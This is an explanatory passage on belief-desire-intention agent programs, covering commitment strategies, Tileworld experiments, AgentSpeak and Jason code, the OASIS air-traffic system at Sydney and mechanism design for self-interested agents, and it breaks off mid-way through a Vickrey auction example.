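Rao and Georgeff's solution is for the program to keep its chosen course of action and reconsider it only when something significant has changed. The program therefore has to store its choice, and this stored choice is the intention. The air-traffic program on trial at Sydney worked this way, keeping a landing order until every aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed the next one could land at its assigned time. A change in the wind did not make it recalculate the order if the aircraft could still land on schedule.

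This solution assumes, as Rao and Georgeff mention only briefly, that the program can tell immediately whether a change might be significant. If checking took as long as choosing again, storing the choice would save no time.

Beliefs, goals and intentions can be simpler in a program than the words suggest. Georgeff says that an intention may simply be a set of running threads that the program can interrupt when it receives new information. By that standard, a scheduling program with a database, a list of jobs and a current plan already has most of what the model requires, but it usually lacks a rule for when to abandon the plan.

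### Bratman's theory of planning

Bratman, whose account of planning inspired the model, concluded that people form plans instead of deciding from moment to moment because their time and attention are limited. Once they have settled a question, they can stop weighing every alternative.

The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates the theory with someone who has to feed four people for a weekend. The intention to cook pasta on Saturday leads to a second intention, to go to the grocery shop for the ingredients, and makes many options irrelevant, such as visiting a music shop. The plan is only partial, since it includes buying cheese but leaves open how many grams to buy and the order in which things go into the trolley.

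The parcel router would benefit in the same way. It cannot compare every way of sharing out a thousand parcels among fifty carriers, but if it treats its existing bookings as settled, each new parcel adds only fifty options. The resulting bookings may not be the best possible, but the router can make them in time.

Bratman, David Israel and the AI researcher Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design called the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA). An IRMA agent has a filter that discards options incompatible with its current plans, and an override that lets an unusually promising option through. Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then hears that a favourite artist will perform near home that day. The override lets the person consider the concert, though they may still decide to go to New York.

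The override has to take less computation than full deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. Cariani adds that it must therefore make mistakes. If it let through only the options the agent would go on to choose, it would already have done the work of deliberation.

Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little to a programmer, because intentions can still have a separate role in the program.

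In the panel discussion, Pollack distinguished Bratman's theory from BDI models and the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which people often confuse with it. Bratman's Claim, as she calls it, is that rational agents focus their reasoning on the intentions they already have and tend to skip options that conflict with them. A BDI model is any model of practical reasoning that uses beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not it includes this claim. PRS is a programming environment for building BDI applications, and its users decide how the intentions behave. Accepting Bratman's Claim requires accepting BDI models, but someone who rejects the claim can still find the models useful.

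A successful PRS application shows that the programming environment is useful, but it supports Bratman's Claim only if the designers made the program stick to its intentions and this helped it succeed. Testing the claim requires comparing agents that differ only in how firmly they commit to their intentions.

### Three ways to keep a commitment

A commitment strategy is the rule that determines when an agent gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three:

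- **Blind commitment:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- **Single-minded commitment:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it, or no longer believes that it is possible.
- **Open-minded commitment:** the agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal.

An agent may desire incompatible things, such as two aircraft landing on one runway at the same moment. Goals here are the desires it has chosen to pursue. They must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. If it stops believing a goal is possible, it must drop that goal. An open-minded agent therefore gives up an intention whenever a single-minded one would, and in some other cases too.

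Suppose the router intends that carrier B will deliver a parcel by Friday. The table shows how it responds to four pieces of news, each arriving on its own.

| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has delivered the parcel | Drops the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| A flood has closed B's depot until next week | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The customer has cancelled the order, though B could still deliver | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
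| Carrier A has cut its price from 6 to 1 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described a blindly committed agent as one that rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. They also require an agent to believe that what it intends is possible, so after the flood, the blindly committed router can keep its intention only by ignoring the news of the flood.

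The price cut shows that commitment can have a drawback. Carrier A is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the router and B is still worth 4, so A has the higher expected utility. All three routers stay with B because B can still deliver and delivery is still their goal. An override triggered by large price cuts would make them reconsider.

The definitions can apply to an end, such as the parcel arriving by Friday, or to a means, such as sending it with B. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. After the flood, such a router gives up on B but still intends the parcel to arrive by Friday, so it looks for another carrier. It does not reconsider B merely because A has become cheaper.

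Rao and Georgeff also prove what each strategy guarantees, assuming that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. If the flood is permanent, the router can drop its intention only by coming to believe, falsely, that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent will also come to believe that it has succeeded, provided it keeps believing that success is possible until it succeeds. An open-minded agent will too, provided it keeps success as a goal. Rao and Georgeff concede that an agent cannot ensure that these conditions hold. In 1995 they declined to call any one strategy correct and left the choice to the designer.

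### Experiments in the Tileworld

A designer needs to know how much commitment helps and in which environments. Researchers studied this with the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around the grid pushing tiles into holes to score points, while holes appear and disappear. The experimenter sets how fast the world changes and how the agent divides its time between reasoning and acting. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best split depends largely on the environment.

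Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, removed the tiles from the Tileworld simulation, so that an agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent knew where every hole was and planned a route to one at a time. A cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every step, a bold agent finished its plan first, and others reconsidered at fixed intervals. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness as the share of possible points it scored.

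The longer planning takes, the more caution slows an agent down. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, later used a grid of 20 by 20 squares on which each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock. They called the number of ticks per step of the agent dynamism. Suppose planning takes four steps and the nearest hole is ten squares away. A bold agent, which plans once, gets there in 14 steps, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, takes 50. At a dynamism of 20, no hole lasts longer than 48 steps, so the cautious agent arrives too late even if the hole appeared as it set out. If planning took no time, both would need ten steps, and the cautious one could also turn towards any closer hole that appeared on the way.

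Georgeff later summarised the 1991 results as showing that neither decision theory nor conventional programming gave the right answer. An agent that replanned at every change collected points less efficiently than one that kept its plans and replanned only at crucial moments. A program that never abandoned a plan did better than the constant replanner when the world changed slowly, but did much worse as the world changed faster.

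In Cariani's slightly different reading of the same experiments, agents that finish every plan do best when the world changes slowly, and cautious agents do best when it changes very fast. Georgeff and Cariani use "bold" for different agents. Georgeff's bold agent reconsiders at crucial moments, while Cariani's, which he would call stubborn, never reconsiders before finishing its plan.

Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, described in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agent had more to reason about because it needed to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent did modestly better than the least committed one, and the difference was statistically significant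 at every speed except the slowest and the fastest.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank. In a slow world an agent has plenty of time to think, so it gains little by thinking less. As the pace increases, time spent deliberating does more harm. But at very high speeds an agent completes so few tasks that missing a good opportunity matters more. Beyond a certain point, firmer commitment brought no further improvement.

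Commitment never did harm in Pollack's experiment, but in Schut and Wooldridge's the cautious agent sometimes did better than the bold one. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most. This fits Bratman's explanation that commitment is valuable mainly because it saves reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge attribute the bold agent's lead in slow worlds to the fact that it makes sense to stick to a plan when little is changing, but that does not explain why replanning should do any harm when it takes no time.

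### An agent that decides when to reconsider

Earlier experimenters fixed an agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set its own level while running. They drew on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as another action that can bring a benefit but takes time. Schut and Wooldridge's agent deliberates when it expects the benefit to outweigh the time spent, and otherwise takes the next step of its plan.

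Calculating the exact value of deliberation would take too long, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough estimate. It divides the average distance from its position to the squares of the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its target is closer than the result, it keeps walking. For example, if the target is six squares away and the average distance is ten, the agent keeps walking when it expects one new hole, because the result is ten. When it expects two, the result is five, so it stops to reconsider.

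When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents however fast the world changed. As planning became slower, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, with far fewer moves. It became less committed as the world sped up, as one would expect, and also as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more changes occur during a long planning period, so an agent has reason to replan sooner.

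The adaptive agent has an advantage few real programs would share, because its designers programmed it with the rate at which holes appear, and that rate never changed. Schut and Wooldridge planned to have later agents learn the rate themselves.

Cariani objects more broadly that the rule is a heuristic for one game. It ignores how many points the holes are worth and whether a new one is close to the agent. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is sufficiently valuable in a respect that takes almost no effort to check. Price would be such a respect for the router, which could compare A's new price with B's as soon as the message arrived and deliberate only if the gap was large. The designer would still have to choose which features to watch and how large a gap should count.

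### From a grid to a building

Pollack acknowledges that the Tileworld gives up realism for control. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as the speed of the world, and run thousands of trials, which no working airport would allow. The experiments can therefore show that commitment sometimes improves performance, and how the benefit varies with the world's speed and planning time. But an engineer cannot use them to find the best level of commitment for handling aircraft or parcels. That level depends on how long planning takes and how much is lost when an opportunity is missed, and both differ between applications.

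The simplified grid also removes some of the difficulties that lead people to change their plans, because the agent always knows where the holes are and its moves never fail. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, describe a robot called Milou that has neither advantage. Milou takes potato crisps from rooms A and B in a food factory to a laboratory for testing. It sets off for room A and finds the door closed. It could use a second door, but that route goes through a long corridor that is usually cluttered with boxes.

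Milou has to detect that its plan has failed, or it will circle outside the closed door forever. Its sensors give it only a degree of confidence that the door is closed. Parsons and colleagues therefore had the navigation software report, ten times a second, how adequate the current plan was on a scale from 0 to 1. In their simulation, the score fell to 0 at the closed door. The software then found the route through the corridor, which scored only 0.2. The part of the program that handled intentions responded to this low score by sending Milou to room B first.

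None of Rao and Georgeff's three commitment strategies would have produced this switch, because reaching room A had become difficult but was still possible and still a goal. The example makes a good case for grading plans instead of only checking whether they are possible, but it is a single run in a simulated building, with no comparison to a robot that did not switch.

### Too many attitudes or too few

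Decision theorists and planning researchers questioned whether a program needs all three attitudes (beliefs, goals and intentions), while researchers in sociology and distributed AI doubted that these three were enough. Rao and Georgeff replied that all three are necessary in domains that require real-time performance, but they did not claim that the three are enough.

In response to decision theorists, an ordinary decision tree can be converted into a model of beliefs, desires and intentions. If the tree includes a chance that carrier B will be late, the conversion produces one tree in which B is on time and another in which B is late. The probabilities of the two trees represent the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs along their branches represent its desires. Its intentions are the branches selected by a rule such as maximising expected utility. The model can therefore reproduce the decision-theoretic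 choice when good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs are available, and it can also be used without them.

This conversion shows that the two approaches are compatible, but not that a program needs intentions. A decision theorist can still propose a Markov decision process, a model that lists every state of the environment, every action, and the probability and reward of each result. Solving the model gives a policy, which specifies the best action for every state. An agent with a policy can look up what to do in any state, so it never has to replan or store its current choice. It still needs beliefs about which state it is in, so the objection is to intentions.

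Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tested this alternative in the Tileworld. The number of states grows extremely fast with the size of the grid, because any square may or may not contain a hole. A 4 by 4 grid has 1,048,576 states, a 5 by 5 grid has 838,860,800, and by the same formula a 20 by 20 grid has about 10^123. Simari and Parsons could not solve anything much larger than 4 by 4 exactly, so they used approximations, such as a policy that considered only the three nearest holes.

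On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximate policy outperformed the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better when the world changed slowly and never did worse. Simari and Parsons call their approximations crude, so better ones might outperform the BDI agent on larger grids too. Their results support Bratman's explanation of what intentions are for, because the agent with intentions did better only where a nearly complete calculation was infeasible.

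In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) proved that a BDI agent that always selects the best intention and the best plan acts exactly as the optimal policy prescribes. They explain that BDI programs usually fall short of this because they choose what to achieve before working out what resources it will take or how likely they are to succeed. A designer whose problem is small enough to solve completely should therefore compute the optimal policy instead of using intentions.

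Critics who want attitudes beyond belief, desire and intention have a point, which Rao and Georgeff largely accept. The welding robot in Shoham's story had to remember what it had promised another program, and such a promise is not a belief, a desire or simply an intention. By the time of the panel discussion, critics also complained that the basic model did not cover learning or interaction between agents, while some newer designs included interaction from the start. Pollack answered that Bratman's Claim only had to be compatible with theories of learning and social behaviour, not supply them, and she saw no evidence that agents with intentions were worse at either.

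Another panellist, Milind Tambe, compared BDI systems with Soar, a long-running AI architecture in which an agent selects operators that resemble intentions. He found the two largely compatible, but noted that Soar had a learning mechanism, which the BDI systems appeared to lack. Georgeff recommended a fourth component, a store of ready-made plans, for the same reason he had given for storing intentions. A program with limited time doesn't have time to work out every plan from first principles.

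## How does a belief-desire-intention program run?

A belief-desire-intention program runs in a continuous loop. Rao and Georgeff first wrote the loop for an ideal agent that no computer could run. They then kept the loop but simplified what the agent stores until the program was fast enough for real work. One of these simplifications is the store of ready-made plans that Georgeff recommended.

### The ideal loop

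The program holds its beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures, and a queue holds the events waiting for a response. An event may come from outside, such as a message from a carrier, or from inside the program, such as a new goal. In outline, the loop is:

```
set up the starting beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    options = responses that the queued events make possible
    chosen  = deliberate(options)
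    add chosen to the intentions
    perform an action, if an intention calls for one now
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that have become impossible
```

Suppose an order reaches the parcel router. The router generates options by listing the courses of action that this event opens up, one for each carrier. It then deliberates, choosing among them by expected utility or by whatever rule the designer prefers. It adds its choice to its intentions if the choice is compatible with those it already has. If an intention calls for an action now, such as sending a booking request, the router performs it, and if the intention only requires waiting, it does nothing. It then queues any outside events that occurred during the cycle. Lastly, it clears out the parcels that have arrived and those that no carrier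 can still deliver in time.

The program reads events at the start of each cycle, so it can take one action based on outdated information. If a customer cancels while the router is sending a booking request, the router responds only in the next cycle. Actions therefore have to be short, such as "send a booking request". An action like "deliver the parcel" would stop the router from reading new events for two days.

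No computer could run this loop exactly as Rao and Georgeff describe it. In their logic, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and no procedure can always work out what follows. Even a partial attempt with a theorem prover could take any length of time, and aircraft waiting for instructions would keep flying. Rao and Georgeff would use a theorem prover to study a program's behaviour in advance, but not to run it. The loop also doesn't specify how to list options and deliberate quickly enough.

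### What the working version gives up

The working version is a simplified form of the PRS programming environment and its successor, dMARS. Its beliefs are plain facts about the present that the program can look up, such as "B's depot is open" or "parcel 17 is in bay 4". It cannot store an alternative ("the Leeds depot or the Bradford depot is shut") or a rule ("if the river floods, B's depot will shut"). If the router learns that one of two depots has shut, but not which, the programmer has to decide in advance what it should record. If it records neither closure, it may book a depot that is shut, and if it records both, it rules out one that is open. The programmer has to write rules as plans instead, such as one that marks B's depot as shut when the river floods.

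Those plans come from a library that people write beforehand. Each plan has a trigger, which is the event that makes it relevant, and a context condition, which must hold for the program to use it. Its body lists actions and subgoals, which are goals that the program achieves by choosing further plans from the library. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) gives an example from the program that Sydney airport tried out. The trigger is the news that an aircraft has reached a checkpoint. The context condition is that the program has an estimated arrival time for that checkpoint and a limit on how far the aircraft may stray from it. The body subtracts the estimate from the actual arrival time. If the difference is within the limit, the plan ends. Otherwise, it sets the subgoal of constructing a new plan for the aircraft.

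With a plan library, the program generates options just by matching events against triggers and checking context conditions. But it cannot invent a course of action. If both carriers are shut and nobody has written a plan for hiring a courier, the router fails to deliver the parcel, even if its database contains a courier's telephone number. The library also settles some choices before the program starts. An aircraft could meet its landing time by flying low at full speed, but Rao and Georgeff explain that the Sydney library offered only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Leaving out the others saved the program time, which is sensible as long as the airport's priority is saving fuel.

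The program stores each intention as a stack of partly executed plans. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the program chooses a plan for the subgoal and puts it on top of the stack. When that plan finishes, the program returns to the one underneath. Ordinary software keeps track of its subroutines in the same way, but PRS can keep many stacks at once and run them in parallel, put them in order, or suspend one until some condition holds.

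The program chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so the choice can use the latest facts. However, it does not look ahead for conflicts between intentions. For example, if two parcels need the last place on the six o'clock van and neither intention has reached the step that reserves it, the program will detect the conflict only when the second reservation fails.

The designer can also control how readily the program reconsiders its intentions. Rao and Georgeff end the loop with a procedure that determines which changes to the intentions become events. Changes that the procedure leaves out never reach the option generator, so different settings produce different kinds of commitment.

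### Nine cycles for one parcel

Suppose the router has a library of four plans:

| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send with B | New goal: deliver a parcel | B's depot is open | Get a label for B; ask B to collect; wait for delivery |
| Send with A | New goal: deliver a parcel | A's depot is open | Get a label for A; ask A to collect; wait for delivery |
| Print label | New goal: get a label | The printer is working | Print the label |
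| Cancel order | News that a customer has cancelled | A carrier has a booking for the parcel | Give up the delivery goal; cancel the booking |

Both depots are open when an order arrives for parcel 17. The router uses the original estimates, which made B worth 4 and A worth 3.

| Cycle | Event it handles | Plan it adopts | Action | End of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: deliver parcel 17 | Send with B | None, because the first step is a subgoal | No news |
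| 2 | New goal: get a label for B | Print label, on top of Send with B | Prints B's label | Print label finishes and leaves the stack |
| 3 | None | None | Asks B to collect | B replies that a flood has shut its depot, so the router drops Send with B as impossible |
| 4 | Delivery goal has no plan | Send with A | None, because the first step is a subgoal | No news |
| 5 | New goal: get a label for A | Print label, on top of Send with A | Prints A's label | Print label finishes and leaves the stack |
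| 6 | None | None | Asks A to collect | A agrees to come at four o'clock |
| 7 | A's reply | None | None, because Send with A is waiting | At three, the customer cancels |
| 8 | News of the cancellation | Cancel order, in a second stack | Gives up the delivery goal | Send with A disappears along with the goal |
| 9 | None | None | Cancels A's collection | Cancel order finishes, and no intentions remain |

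When Send with B failed, the router still had the goal of delivering parcel 17, so it chose again from its plan library using its current beliefs. None of the plans contains the instruction "if B fails, try A". If A's depot had been shut too, no plan would have fitted and the goal would have failed. To alert a person in that case, the designer would need to add a fifth plan.

The router does not undo what a failed plan has already done, so B's label is still in the printer tray. This wastes a label, but if the plan had already paid B, the router would need another plan to recover the money.

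The loop's two dropping steps did not deal with the cancellation, because A had not delivered the parcel and still could. The router stopped only because someone had written the plan Cancel order. Without it, A would have collected the parcel at four and delivered it to a customer who no longer wanted it. A designer who wants the open-minded commitment described earlier therefore has to provide for it, either with a plan like this one or with code that removes unwanted goals.

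An ordinary procedure for the same job would stop when B refused unless its programmer had added code to catch the refusal and try A. The cancellation is harder to handle because it can arrive at any moment, so the procedure has to check for it between steps and include code to undo the right things at each point.

A programmer can write all of that, so a procedure and a plan library differ mainly in where the code goes. The procedure has to handle each disturbance everywhere it might occur, while the library handles it in one place. Rao and Georgeff report that users could write plans for the essential situations first and add more specific ones while debugging, without modifying the existing plans. In an air combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics took two months when Fortran rules modelled their reasoning, and less than a day after plans replaced the rules. Part of that speedup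 probably came from using a higher-level language, which would have helped even without intentions.

Adding a plan can still change what the program does in situations that already worked. If a team adds the plan Send with C, whose context condition always holds, C may start to receive parcels that used to go to B, so the team has to retest the old situations. A plan library is also harder to read than a procedure, because no single page shows the order of the steps.

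### AgentSpeak(L) and Jason

PRS and dMARS were working systems that had developed through use, and the logics of belief and intention described them only loosely. In 1996 Rao tried to bring theory and practice closer by starting from the systems. He defined AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that kept their essential features and had precise rules for how the interpreter runs a program.

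An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a set of plans. Leaving out the wait for delivery, Send with B looks like this:

```
+!deliver(P) : open(b) <- !label(P, b); book(b, P).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, and `+!` marks it as a new goal. The context condition comes between the colon and the arrow, and the body follows the arrow. An exclamation mark in the body marks a subgoal, so the agent chooses a plan for `label` but performs `book` directly. Capital letters stand for variables, so the plan works for any parcel P.

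Rao divided deliberation among three selection functions, which pick the event to handle, a plan from those that fit, and the intention to advance. Jason, a widely used interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, supplies simple defaults for all three. It takes the oldest event, uses the first suitable plan in the file, and advances the intentions in turn. A Jason router with these defaults would choose B, worth 4, over A, worth 3, only because B's plan comes first in the file. It would still choose B after its estimate for B had fallen. To make it compare expected utilities, the programmer has to replace the plan-selection function with one written in Java or put the comparison into the plans' context conditions. A program can therefore have beliefs, goals and intentions without choosing the action that is best by any measure.

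Jason also leaves recovery from failure to the programmer. When a plan for delivering P fails, Jason creates an event written `-!deliver(P)`. If no plan responds to this event, and the goal was not a subgoal of some larger plan, Jason abandons the intention. One more line makes the agent try again, as the router did in cycle 4:

```
-!deliver(P) : true <- !deliver(P).
```

The line is risky because, if both depots are shut, each retry fails immediately and triggers the line again until a depot opens or somebody stops the agent. A safer version would limit the number of attempts or wait between them.

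Rao's original language covered how a single agent reasons but not how agents communicate. Jason added messages. B's agent can tell the router about the flood, and the router stores this as a belief along with its source. B's agent can also ask the router to achieve something, and the request becomes one of the router's goals.

*Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* identifies some omissions in Rao's definition and rebuilds it as a more detailed formal model. This precision also matters for verification, because proofs about a program's behavior require exact rules for how it runs.

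Programmers can get the behaviour of a Jason agent without a special language. *Evaluating BDI Agents in ROS* compares Jason, connected to the Robot Operating System (a common framework for robot software), with a Python program that did the same two jobs, steering a single robot and sharing out tasks among several robots by auction. Neither job was enough to judge which version tolerated faults better, so the researchers added an experiment devoted to faults. A plan library is mainly supposed to improve recovery, which tasks that go smoothly hardly test.

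### OASIS at Sydney airport

The best-documented early program of this kind is OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling), built for Sydney's airport. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, which Georgeff directed, developed it with the national aviation authority. It assisted the Flow Director, the controller who decides the landing order of arriving aircraft and tells pilots to speed up, slow down, change route or circle. The airport could land up to 60 aircraft an hour in good weather on two crossing runways, but as few as 12 with other combinations of runways.

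Ljungberg and Lucas describe five agents that served the whole airport, plus one agent for each arriving aircraft, including those that radar had not yet detected.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sequencer | Decides the landing order and gives each aircraft a landing time |
| Trajectory checker | Decides whether a proposed instruction would bring aircraft too close together |
| Wind model | Estimates the wind that aircraft will meet, using observations from the aircraft agents |
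| Coordinator | Manages the other agents' tasks |
| User interface | Handles all communication with the Flow Director |
| One agent per aircraft | Predicts when the aircraft can land, checks its progress, and works out changes of speed or route that would meet its landing time |

The sequencer often had too little time to find the best order. It searched for orders with less and less total delay, and could stop at any time with the best one it had found. If that order left out some aircraft, the sequencer added them at the end, first come, first served.

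Ljungberg and Lucas give an example with three aircraft of the same type, S1 and S2 from the south and N from the north. Without instructions, S1 would land at 01:01, N at 01:02 and S2 at 01:03, but the runway needs three minutes between landings. The sequencer brings S1 forward to 01:00 and gives N 01:03 and S2 01:06, for a total delay of four minutes. Leaving S1 at 01:01 would push N back to 01:04 and S2 to 01:07, for a total delay of six minutes.

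Each aircraft's agent then looks for a way to meet its landing time. S1 is flying almost straight towards the airport, so its agent cannot shorten the route and proposes raising its descent speed from 300 to 320 knots. N has to lose one minute, but circling takes at least four, so its agent offers the Flow Director a choice between slowing N to 280 knots and sending it 7.5 nautical miles further. The Flow Director chooses the lower speed. When N passes a radio beacon one minute late, its agent detects the delay and proposes going back to 300 knots, which still lets N land at 01:03.

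N's agent kept its goal but changed how it would achieve it, as the router did when it switched from B to A. If N had been so late that no change of speed or route would help, its agent would have asked the sequencer for a new landing time, and S2 would have had to land later too.

Ljungberg and Lucas call the design inherently robust because one aircraft's agent can fail without stopping the others. This protection does not cover the sequencer, which every aircraft agent needs to get a new landing time.

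In 1992 OASIS ran on simulated traffic, with 65 arrivals over three and a half hours, or about 19 an hour. That was roughly a third of Sydney's best rate. By 1995 it was receiving live radar data alongside the controllers' existing system, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. According to a later summary of the project, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the system could handle more than a hundred aircraft agents, the prototype successfully completed its operational tests in April 1995, and the institute was developing a commercial version, HORIZON, for release in late 1997.

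Sydney ended up with a system called MAESTRO instead of OASIS. According to Airservices Australia's *Annual Report 1998–99* (1999), the government body, which runs the country's air traffic control, had started a project to help controllers sequence Sydney's arrivals and expected the new system to enter service early in 2000. It commissioned MAESTRO ahead of the Sydney Olympics, according to its *Airservices Annual Report 2000 2001* (2001). Ljungberg and Lucas had discussed MAESTRO in 1992 as one of OASIS's rivals. It was a conventional program written in the language Ada and was already in use at Orly airport in Paris. At that time it considered only one runway, while OASIS could handle several.

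MAESTRO calculates how much time each aircraft needs to gain or lose while it is up to ninety minutes away. Pilots can then save fuel by making small speed changes while cruising instead of circling near the airport. Flight International later reported that Airservices had extended MAESTRO to aircraft 1,000 nautical miles from Sydney, saving more than nine tonnes of carbon dioxide a day.

Sydney's choice of MAESTRO shows that a conventional program could do enough of the job. It is weaker evidence that the agent design had failed, because OASIS had passed its tests and buyers consider more than a program's design. MAESTRO had been in service for years, and the institute that built OASIS closed in 1999.

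### Intentions that other programs can see

In OASIS, an agent could find out what another agent intended only by asking it in a message. In a factory where different suppliers provide the scheduler, the energy manager and the vehicles, a program may not know which program to ask. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes keeping intentions in a shared store that all the programs in a plant can use while they run.

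If engineers turn a goal into machine settings and don't record the reason for the goal, a machine may keep working on an order that the customer has cancelled, because nothing connects its settings to the order. Two programs may also pursue incompatible goals until one misses a target or the plant shuts down. The Contract Net does not prevent this, since its messages don't include why a program is requesting a resource.

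Each record in the store gives an intention's goal, general strategy, requirements and source, and the situation in which it applies. When a program forms a plan, it registers the intention, and a monitor compares it with every active one. If two intentions need the same resource at overlapping times under incompatible limits, the monitor reports the conflict before either program acts. PRS could not report such a conflict in advance for the two parcels and the van, because its stacks did not show what a later step would need.

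Markaj and colleagues tested the idea with two programs. A production scheduler registered a batch that would use about 92% of the plant's peak electrical load from 14:00 to 16:00. An energy manager registered a limit of 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. The monitor reported that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points, and the system suggested delaying it until 17:00 or reducing its demand. A language model turned the two registered sentences into records, and ordinary code compared them. The system only gives advice, which a person or the program that owns the intention can reject.

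The test used a simple simulation of a plant's electrical load, and a few lines of code comparing 92 with 80 would have found the conflict. A harder test would involve hundreds of intentions from teams that describe the same furnace in different words. Programs can also update or retire an intention in the store, for example when an order is cancelled, but the test did not include a cancellation. In a real plant, the sales software would still have to report the cancellation to the store, or the machine would carry on as before.

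## What if the agents serve different owners?

The production scheduler and the energy manager served the same plant, so neither had a reason to register a false intention. The factory machines in the Contract Net example could also bid truthfully because one company owned them all. Suppose instead that three companies each own a machine, and a buyer's program asks the machines' agents what they would charge for a job. An agent that serves its owner well may exaggerate its costs, and the buyer's engineers cannot correct this because they do not control the agent's code.

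### Working nodes that do not comply

Designers of distributed systems traditionally classify the computers in a network, or nodes, as correct if they follow the protocol and faulty if they don't. In the most pessimistic model, a faulty node is "Byzantine", meaning it may do anything, including crash, send contradictory messages or sabotage the others. Known protocols still work if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine.

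When nodes belong to different owners, every owner may gain by changing the software. A protocol that tolerates misbehaviour by a third of the nodes doesn't help if all of them misbehave. Shneidman and Parkes pointed out in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* that much research on peer-to-peer networks nevertheless assumed that users would run the software as supplied.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, describe a network that must choose its most powerful computer to run a demanding task. Each node reports its power, and the nodes then agree on a winner. The designer's code is correct, but the network keeps choosing weak computers because administrators have realized that the chore slows down the winner's own jobs and have edited the code to report less power. In practice, Internet users had already changed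 their connection settings to get better service at other people's expense, and participants in shared computing projects had cheated to raise their credit for work contributed.

Shneidman and Parkes treat this "rational manipulation" as a separate class of failure. A rational node deviates from the protocol only when its owner gains, whereas a Byzantine node may deviate arbitrarily. Assuming rationality therefore helps the designer. If the designer can predict when an owner would gain by deviating, they can choose rules that make following the protocol the better option.

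### Rules of Encounter

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied this idea to software agents in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. They imagined engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to agree on how their companies' handheld assistants should schedule appointments with one another. Each company would still program its own assistant to serve its own customers, so the engineers could settle only the rules of negotiation. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted to tell them what properties different rules had. Efficient rules, for example, lead to agreements that can't be made better for one agent without being made worse for another. Under stable rules, no agent gains by abandoning the strategy that the designers expect.

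Stability distinguishes this work from research on "social laws" for agents, which resemble traffic regulations. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) explains that agents follow social laws because their designer made them. An agent might do better by disobeying when all the others obey. A standards committee, unlike a designer who controls all the agents, cannot ignore this possibility.

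The general theory is mechanism design, which Jennings mentioned as one way to contain emergent behaviour. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines who gets what and who pays whom, based on what the participants do. The designer starts with the outcome they want and looks for rules that lead self-interested participants to it.

### A procurement auction

Suppose the three machines have costs of 4, 6 and 9 for the buyer's job. The buyer wants the cheapest machine to do it but does not know the costs.

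The obvious rule is to give the job to the lowest bidder and pay what it bid. Under this rule, an agent that bids its true cost makes no profit, so the agent with a cost of 4 has to guess how high it can bid and still win. If it guesses that its rivals will bid 8, it may bid 7 and lose to the agent with a cost of 6. The job then costs 2 more than necessary. Owners also have a reason to spend money predicting one another's bids.

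The economist William Vickrey analysed a better rule in 1961. The lowest bidder still wins, but the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If everyone bids truthfully, the machine with a cost of 4 wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2. The table shows what happens if it bids something else while the others bid 6 and 9.

| Bid | Result | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wins | 6 | 2 |
| 4 (its true cost) | Wins | 6 | 2 |
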